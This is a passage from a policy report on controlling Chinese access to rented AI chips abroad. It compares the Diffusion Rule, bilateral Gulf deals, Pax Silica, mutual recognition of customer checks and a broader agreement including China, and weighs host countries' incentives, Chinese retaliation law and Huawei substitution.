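Few countries would have concentrated all their chips in this way. But the caps alone could not have stopped a determined government from training such a model, so the rule also depended on its conditions for data centres.

### How the Diffusion Rule dealt with cloud computing

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS attached conditions to the approvals cloud companies needed to expand abroad, rather than requiring a licence for each rental. A company from a Tier 1 country could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres across Tier 2 if it met 19 requirements, including ones on security, staff vetting and record-keeping. It also had to check its customers and tell the authorities when anyone trained an advanced model.

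The authorisation required an American company to keep at least 50% of its AI computing in the United States and at least 75% in Tier 1 as a whole, and to put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2, but no more than 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

A separate control required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced models from one country to another, unless the developer had published them. BIS was mainly worried that a subsidiary would train a large model on approved chips and then send the weights to China. A Chinese developer could have avoided this control by publishing the model or training a slightly smaller one.

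The national caps might have done more to limit Chinese rentals. If two-thirds of the computing in ChinaTalk's central estimate for remote access is in South-East Asia, Chinese companies use the equivalent of about 680,000 H100s there. The basic caps for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia totalled about 200,000. Approved companies could have imported more chips, but they would have had to check their customers.

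### Why the rule failed

The 18 favoured countries did not include Poland or the Baltic states, all NATO members that had strongly supported American security policy. CSIS suspects that Washington also considered how closely a country's re-export controls and enforcement resembled its own. That was a reasonable test for an export control system, but applying it showed several close allies that the United States did not fully trust them.

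CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Analysts had projected that its data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of it. The rule threatened the plans of Chinese tenants and also those of the American company Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably have exceeded the 7% limit.

CSIS also warned that Tier 2 countries might, over time, cooperate on less advanced AI technology that did not depend on Washington. The exemption for published models gave them a reason to build on open models, many of which come from China. One defence of the rule was that few of these countries needed more than their caps. CSIS replied that telling a country it is unlikely to succeed is very different from forbidding it to try.

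Some countries would have benefited. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, could have placed small orders without one.

Companies had 120 days to prepare for most of the rule and a year for some security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced compute resources*. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. It promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal came 18 months later in the remote access rule, which has brought back looser tiers without national caps.

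### The draft that Washington withdrew

In early 2026, the Trump administration considered another tiered system, this one based on order size instead of the buyer's country. The Commerce Department sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

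Under the draft, small orders, reportedly of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, would have faced the lightest review. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed its government to give assurances to Washington. Orders of 200,000 or more might have required security guarantees or investment in American data centres. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) says that the largest buyers would have had to provide both.

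The top tier was for enormous projects, since 200,000 GB300s have about 15 times the TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a Tier 2 country by default. But the lower tiers would have affected allies too, because the draft would have required American approval for exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

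Fudan University expected that operators of medium-sized clusters would have to disclose who rented their computing. This would have given BIS much of the information that a common customer check would collect. Fudan argued that the disclosure rule would also have turned data centres in Europe and South-East Asia into American "enclaves", because operators would have had to choose between their chip supply and their customers' confidence. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion but that its licence requirements were too broad. He worried that the administration wanted them as leverage over allies rather than for security.

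A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

Three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups that would sell complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models and security measures abroad. The US government could then influence foreign data centres through a few chosen suppliers, which would be easier to supervise than thousands of separate orders. But the arrangement would not cover a Malaysian cloud company that bought its own servers.

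### The Gulf agreements

When the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed direct negotiations between governments as one possible replacement. Negotiations with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia became the main examples.

The United States and the Emirates announced an AI partnership in May 2025, along with plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones, prevent diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The two governments said they would regulate access to the campus and reserve its computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Those terms address rentals more directly than most export control agreements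 do, because they limit who may sell the computing.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. According to Fudan University, the Emirates accepted conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, and committed about $1.4 trillion to American energy and AI projects over ten years. Saudi Arabia also agreed to invest in the United States. The Commerce Department later said that officials had discussed making this approach to the Gulf a formal policy.

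Few host countries could afford the same terms. The Emirati pledge is roughly three times Malaysia's annual economic output. Malaysia, Vietnam or Indonesia would have to offer something else, such as inspections, customer records or trade concessions.

Bilateral deals let Washington set terms to suit each country's law and politics. The Emirates could promise to remove Huawei equipment, while Singapore could offer to facilitate inspections. But a Chinese customer can look for the country with the weakest terms. Malaysia's trade agreement also shows that a strong promise may not last if the tariff deal behind it collapses.

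Bilateral deals do not by themselves make host countries share information with one another. If the United States made agreements with its five listed countries and Vietnam, those six countries would need another 15 bilateral agreements (6 × 5 ÷ 2) to exchange customer data directly with one another. Washington could pass the information along instead, but the host governments would then depend on it to tell them about customers in neighbouring countries.

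### What Pax Silica covers

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chip factories to data centres. Jacob Helberg of the State Department signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Ten more countries signed in June 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*. The European Commission signed for the EU that month, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

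In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they will try to give trusted partners access to AI technology and build trusted networks that include data centres, but the declaration doesn't require licences or checks on cloud customers. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which could include export controls, though each country keeps its own. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has slightly firmer wording, with a reference to "countries or entities of concern" that the copy on the Lithuanian government's website lacks.

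The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that creates no new policy instruments. It describes the group as a way to separate allies, who help build the technology and get priority in a crisis, from clients, who can buy it on American terms. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts the group's promise of access with the Diffusion Rule's restrictions.

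The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it identifies two kinds of assets to protect: sensitive technologies, which include goods, software and knowledge whose illicit transfer could help a hostile country's military, and critical infrastructure, which includes ports, energy networks and digital systems.

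A data centre in Singapore could fall into the second group, but the main concern for that group is disruption, hostile control or the exposure of data. A Chinese company that quietly rents chips to train a model causes none of these. The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience that could take up customer checks. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

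Membership did not protect Singapore from American controls either. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, the same date that BIS put on its press release about the remote access rule. The rule included Singapore on the list of five countries, and none of the other four signed the declaration.

Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to provide $250 million, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026). A separate proposal of up to $50 million would use cryptographic records to verify cargo, starting in Panama. These records might help customs officers find diverted servers, but they would not identify who was renting servers.

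The declaration does not name China, but the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily clearly took China to be the target. The newspaper's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose their own companies customers.

### Recognising one another's customer checks

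Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the others' customer checks as equivalent to its own. Suppose a provider in Johor traces a customer to its ultimate parent company under Malaysian rules. A provider in Singapore could rely on the result, and BIS could accept it as evidence when deciding whether the Malaysian provider should get easier access to chips.

Customs authorities already recognise each other's vetting of trusted traders. In 2014, the United States and Singapore agreed to recognise each other's programmes for vetting companies with secure supply chains, whose goods then face fewer inspections. A similar agreement for cloud providers could reward vetted companies with faster chip licences. Wolf's standards offer a similar incentive, since countries that adopt them would face less paperwork when trading with one another.

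Members would need to agree on whom to check, what to record and how to audit the results, but not on which customers to refuse. The arrangement might therefore be easier to defend in Malaysia than a ban on Chinese customers.

The main weakness of this flexible approach is that, even with perfect checks, a Chinese company could still rent chips if the host country allowed it and the provider did not need new American hardware. Members would also need to review one another's work and suspend recognition when they found serious failures, because one careless regulator could give a customer a misleading certificate that every other member would trust.

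### An agreement that includes China

China favors broader arrangements. In July 2025 its government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Science and Technology Daily argues that a few countries should not set the rules for a technology that affects everyone. Such a global body would be more likely to discuss safety standards and access for poorer countries than to help the United States restrict Chinese companies.

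An agreement on computing that included China would therefore need a different purpose. Members might limit the largest training runs in every country, or require developers to report them, regardless of who owned the chips. A Shanghai company could then rent a cluster in Johor under the same conditions as a California company, and host countries would no longer have to choose between China and the United States as trading partners.

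An agreement could also include the chips inside China, which probably supply most of the country's AI computing and which controls on foreign data centres cannot cover.

To verify an agreement, inspectors would need access to data centres in both China and the United States, including some that do military work or hold valuable commercial secrets. Their job would be harder than that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material that it can measure and seal, because a data centre can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one within minutes. Neither side could safely give up its own controls without reliable ways to verify how operators use chips.

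### Comparing the seven forms

The speeds in this table are rough judgements based on how long similar arrangements have taken.

| Form | Speed | Coverage of host countries | Legal force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entries | Several years | None of the five countries on the American list | Political commitment that members put into national law | None by the regime |
| A fifth regime | Several years | Few at first | Probably the same as Wassenaar | Shared intelligence and national enforcement |
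| A pact among makers | Months to two years | Indirect, through conditions on new chips | Informal understanding backed by national licences | Checks by exporters and their governments |
| Tiers of access | Months | Broad, through American law | Binding on companies, but not on host governments | Reports and inspections, mainly at approved data centres |
| Bilateral agreements | Months for each country | One country at a time | From a statement of intent to a trade agreement | Whatever the two governments negotiate |
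| Mutual recognition | Probably two years or more | Potentially all major hosts | Binding on providers once members pass national laws | Customer records, audits and reviews by other members |
| A wider AI agreement | Many years | Potentially all, including China and the United States | Could be a treaty | Inspections or technical methods that governments have yet to agree on |

Governments could combine these forms. Washington could put the same annex on customer checks into each bilateral agreement, starting with Singapore, and recognise checks done in every country that signed. Each new agreement would extend a common standard without requiring all the host countries to negotiate together. Singapore would probably want a clause entitling it to any easier terms that Malaysia or Vietnam later obtained, since its providers would otherwise face stricter rules than their competitors there.

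## Would partners join, and would joint controls work better than American ones?

Joint controls would probably work better than American ones alone, mainly because host governments can find and stop rentals of chips already in their data centres. The United States can restrict new chips without their help. But a host country that joined would lose rental income and risk Chinese retaliation, and each country that joins makes staying out more profitable for its neighbours. Most hosts would therefore want something in return, probably easier access to chips.

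### Does Washington need their agreement?

The case for acting alone is that the United States controls the supply. American export law covers almost every leading AI chip, and no other country makes a comparable chip in large numbers. A cloud company that wants to grow has to satisfy its American suppliers, whatever its own government thinks. Ten days after BIS released the remote access rule, the press reported that Nvidia had halted server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, although none of those governments had changed a law.

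Washington can also change its own rules quickly, whereas in the 1990s it had to negotiate each new supercomputer threshold with Japan. The chips beyond its control will matter less over time. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, today's chips would make up an eighth of the total in three years.

However, a data centre that is refused new chips can still rent out the ones it has. BIS first has to learn of the rental, then get the records and prove who the customer was. The evidence is in the host country, where American officials cannot search a building or compel a witness to speak. For example, two governments have investigated Megaspeed since early 2025 without announcing charges against it.

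Allen and Goldston say the "key ingredients" of an effective control include a partner's legal powers, enforcement capacity and willingness to act. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that separate national rules leave gaps between jurisdictions, where evasion tends to happen. It predicts that controls on hardware alone will fail, and calls for governments to also check who uses the most advanced models through the cloud.

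Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China without help from the allies that make memory chips and chip-making equipment.

### An illustration with two host countries

The numbers in this example are invented. Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in country A and 40,000 in country B. Providers in A could free another 60,000 for them, and providers in B another 15,000. A country that joins the agreement stops all of these rentals, while a country that stays out stops none. Customers move wherever there is room:

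Rentals that move = the smaller of the rentals stopped and the other country's spare capacity

Rentals denied = rentals stopped − rentals that move

| Who joins | Rentals that move | Rentals denied | Left for Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 140,000 |
| A only | 15,000 | 85,000 | 55,000 |
| B only | 40,000 | 0 | 140,000 |
| Both | 0 | 140,000 | 0 |

A small host can matter a great deal, but only after the large one has joined. If B, the small host, joins alone, it achieves nothing, because A has room for all of B's customers. Once A has joined, B's joining denies Chinese companies another 55,000.

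Once A joins, B has more to lose by joining too. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, B's revenue from Chinese customers rises from about $700 million a year to about $960 million. A loses $1.75 billion a year until it finds other tenants.

One way round this is an agreement that takes effect only when enough hosts have signed. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Governments could set a similar condition based on data-centre capacity, so that no host would lose its tenants to a neighbour that hadn't signed.

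American control of supply still matters in this example because export licensing keeps B's spare capacity small. If B could import the equivalent of another 50,000 H100s, 65,000 of A's rentals could move there, and A's decision would deny only 35,000. A's government, in turn, stops the rentals that BIS cannot see.

Real controls would miss some rentals. If they missed a fifth even after both countries joined, the agreement would deny 112,000 instead of 140,000. Some customers would also find it too costly to move, especially if providers in B raised their prices.

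Malaysia looks more like country A, since Johor alone has far more contracted capacity than Indonesia had running in July. But nobody has published figures for how many AI chips each country could free for Chinese customers, so the example can't show how much would move from Johor to Batam.

### What a host government gains and loses

| Subject | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Faster licences or an exemption for local companies | More dependence on terms that Washington can change |
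| Rent | Tenants who want a data centre with a secure chip supply | Large Chinese tenants, and perhaps other customers who dislike the checks |
| The United States | Less risk of penalties for tolerating evasion, and something to trade for lower tariffs | Fewer concessions left to offer later |
| China | A clearer legal defence for local companies that refuse Chinese customers | Retaliation against exporters, investors or the government itself |
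| Administration | Better knowledge of who uses the country's computing | The cost of inspectors and a new law |

The incentives to join differ by country. Malaysia and Thailand depend on Chinese tenants, so losing their rent would hurt. Australia and Japan have less to lose, but their local cloud companies can already buy chips for other customers without an American licence. They might join for security reasons, but Washington can offer them little additional access to chips.

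Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants allied controls to last. When Washington persuaded Japan to restrict exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, some Japanese policymakers and industry leaders feared that the restrictions would provoke Beijing and hurt companies that relied on Chinese customers. Host countries face the same two risks. Exempting local cloud companies would be the most obvious compensation, but it would do little for a landlord whose main tenant had to leave.

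*South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, is more optimistic. ITIF expects that if South Korea cooperates, it will gain access to allied markets, which would "gradually offset" lost exports to China. A gradual offset might be soon enough for a large manufacturer, but a data centre operator has to make loan payments in the meantime. Unlike most exporters, though, operators can rent the same chips to somebody else. Demand for AI computing is so high that many could probably replace a Chinese customer, though perhaps at a lower price.

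Joining as a group also spreads the risk of retaliation. Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, describes in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) how Dutch officials worried that the Netherlands would be the only EU country openly targeting China, and pressed for a common European approach so that Beijing could not single it out. If Malaysia and Indonesia acted at all, they would have the same reason to act together.

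### Who gets the lost sales?

Economists have studied what export controls cost the countries that impose them, though mostly for goods and for American controls. Rogowsky gives the standard warning that Chinese companies can turn to European or Asian suppliers if allies do not impose similar controls.

Satellites are the usual example of the risk in controlling exports alone. In 1999 the United States began to regulate commercial satellite exports as weapons exports, and a European manufacturer responded by advertising satellites without controlled American parts. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, American space companies estimated that export controls had cost them roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012.

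Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2020 that a complete break with China would cost American semiconductor companies 37% of their revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share. The industry's trade association commissioned the study, which assumed a much wider ban than the one that followed. Nvidia reported a smaller but firmer figure, a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025, after Washington required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

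The best evidence on controls already in force comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024), which compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other suppliers. The affected suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and showed no sign of finding replacements at home or in friendly countries. If data centres behave the same way, some will turn away Chinese customers who are well below the threshold.

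None of these studies measures controls on rentals, where buyers have different alternatives. A satellite buyer could switch to a European manufacturer. A Chinese developer has no European equivalent of Nvidia, but it can rent Nvidia chips from another cloud company. In the short run, a provider subject to rental controls therefore risks losing customers to one that is not, and a joint control would reduce that loss by putting both under the same rule.

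The longer-term forecasts are less favourable. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote in an earlier commentary that joint controls might slow China more than American ones but could eventually backfire. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants Washington to combine narrow restrictions with sustained investment at home.

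### How China could punish a company that complies

China objected to the remote access rule on 17 November. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from an understanding between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

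Beijing has new legal tools for this. The most relevant is Decree 835, the April 2026 regulation against what China calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* sets out the procedure. Suppose a provider in Johor cancels a contract with a Shenzhen company in order to obey the American rule:

1. Chinese officials decide whether the American rule is improper. They consider international law, the harm to China, and whether the rental has an "appropriate nexus" with the United States.
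2. If they announce that it is, no organisation or individual may carry out the rule or help to do so. Officials can also send the provider an order that forbids it by name.
3. Officials can put the provider on a Malicious Entity List. They can then freeze its property in China, refuse its staff entry and ban Chinese companies from dealing with it. These measures can extend to companies that the provider controls.
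4. The Shenzhen company can sue the provider in a Chinese court and seek compensation.

In its summary on gov.cn, the Chinese government promises guidance and support for such lawsuits. A Malaysian operator with no property, lenders or suppliers in China might not worry much about them, but an operator that also has data centres in China would have to.

China has used these powers, though not yet over chips. According to CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026), the commerce ministry issued its first blocking order on 2 May, against American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil. On 15 May the justice ministry made the first announcement under Decree 835, against an EU subsidy investigation of the Chinese company Nuctech. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction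 Regulations* (2026) interprets the use of an older regulation, from 2021, for the blocking order as a sign of restraint, but adds that foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries must fully comply with the order.

China put 67 organisations on its Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). A claim in a Nanjing court under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law was settled for 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million). Morgan Lewis now considers dropping a Chinese customer or supplier to obey foreign export controls the riskiest thing a company can do under China's counter-sanctions laws.

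A companion regulation, Decree 834, could interfere with customer checks because it restricts foreign organisations from collecting supply-chain information in China. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that even standard questionnaires may attract scrutiny. Chinese officials might apply the decree to a cloud provider that sent investigators to Shenzhen to trace a customer's owners.

Decree 835 would be harder to use against a provider that was obeying its own country's law. American jurisdiction over a rental in Johor depends on the chip's origin, which Chinese officials can dismiss as too weak a link. Malaysia's link is obvious because the data centre is on its territory.

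Beijing could still retaliate through trade. In June 2026, after the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese companies with alleged military links, Beijing put 10 American companies on an export control list and barred government agencies from buying the products of 46 others (Wang 2026, *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms*). In August it banned dealings with seven more American organisations and tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*.

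Partners are also exposed to Chinese retaliation. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers soon warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. That dispute was about who ran a company, but a host government would probably take it into account when considering a ban on Chinese tenants.

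### Could Huawei replace the rented chips?

Chinese companies could replace some rentals with chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, replacing all the rentals would require the combined computing power of China's domestic chips to more than double. That would take about 2.3 million to 4.1 million of the newest Chinese processors, if they fall as far short of an H100 as Garcia Herrero reports.

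One objection is that controls give Chinese companies a reason to close this gap. A developer that can rent Nvidia chips in Johor has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. If the rentals stop, Huawei gains a customer that pays for its next generation of chips and helps improve Huawei's software. Joint controls would have a stronger effect of this kind than American ones, because they would leave developers fewer alternatives to Huawei.

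Beijing already wants domestic data centres to favour Chinese chips, so Huawei's main problem is making enough chips rather than finding buyers. To make more, it needs advanced manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can help to withhold. Controls on rentals would therefore be less likely to backfire if controls on equipment and memory held. If those failed, ending the rentals might only help Huawei find customers sooner.

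Host countries could buy Huawei chips too. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced a plan for 3,000 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the remarks a day later. Rogowsky recounts that BIS had warned that month that Huawei had developed the chips in violation of American controls and that using them could break the law. Huawei also has few chips to export while demand in China exceeds what it can make. Over several years, though, a host that lost access to Nvidia chips might become one of Huawei's better foreign customers.

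### The cost to American cloud companies

A Chinese company that rents computing power from Amazon or Microsoft pays an American business and depends on American software. If the US government forces it out, it may move to Alibaba or Huawei and never return. Customers in other countries may also leave if they expect American officials to ask for their records next. Fudan University raised this concern about the draft rule that the US government withdrew in March.

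Some of this loss is temporary. American companies can rent the chips to other customers, and the remote access rule doesn't cover smaller rentals. A joint control would also stop a Malaysian competitor from renting the same Nvidia chips to the same Chinese customer. The loss of trust is harder to repair, though it should be smaller if the detailed records stay in the host country.

### Who decides?

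Many partners object less to controls than to having Washington impose them. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions. Five days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns about the MATCH Act. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports both statements. Its publisher, People's Daily Online, is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicising the dispute, but the Dutch prime minister has made the same complaint to other news organisations.

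The intrusion could go further for a host country. Fudan University warned that under the withdrawn draft, American officials might enter foreign data centres and read their operating logs.

Using local inspectors could address the objection to foreign officials, as it did for supercomputers in Britain, Germany and France. Washington could also publish its criteria for listing countries under the remote access rule, so that Malaysia or Thailand would know what it had to do to get off the list. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its list of five.

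Neither step would give partners a say in which customers to refuse. That would require the United States to negotiate the threshold and the headquarters test, and so far it has set both alone.

### Why may China buy chips that it may not rent?

Washington has also made its case harder to believe by allowing AI chip sales to China. Under the policy of January 2026, BIS considers licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies. A company in Shanghai can apply to have 1,000 H200s shipped to its own building. If it wants to rent the same 1,000 chips in Johor, the provider also needs a licence, because their aggregate TPP is about 15.8 million.

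Egan and Heim pointed out that renting out chips through the cloud is easier to control than selling them. A Malaysian minister could reasonably ask why a local company should refuse to rent chips to a customer if Nvidia can then sell that customer the chips instead.

In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds, according to Rogowsky. The month before, BIS had lifted licence requirements on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. A partner might conclude that American controls are for sale, and that Washington could trade them away after the partner had offended Beijing. Park thinks reports of disagreement within the administration over the H20 also cast doubt on the credibility of American policy.

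John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote access rule, saying America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Three days later, on the day the rule took effect, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Both leaders spoke warmly of stable ties but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

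American officials can point out that the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell and that the licences come with conditions. Fudan University lists a ban on military use, third-party testing and a 50% cap on sales, and quotes critics who find these conditions inadequate. Maxwell Roberts of the think tank IAPS doubts that BIS can verify where the chips go or how buyers use them once they reach China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security warn that selling every eligible chip could narrow the American lead.

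The defence bill matters to partners partly because a law would make American policy harder to trade away. An agreement could also require host countries to restrict rentals only of chips that the United States refuses to sell to China, with each restriction lapsing if Washington began to license those sales. Data centres in Johor could then rent H200s, but not B200s, to a Shanghai company that passed a customer check. Chinese companies would keep a good deal of computing power, but Malaysia would no longer be giving up business that Washington allowed Nvidia to keep.
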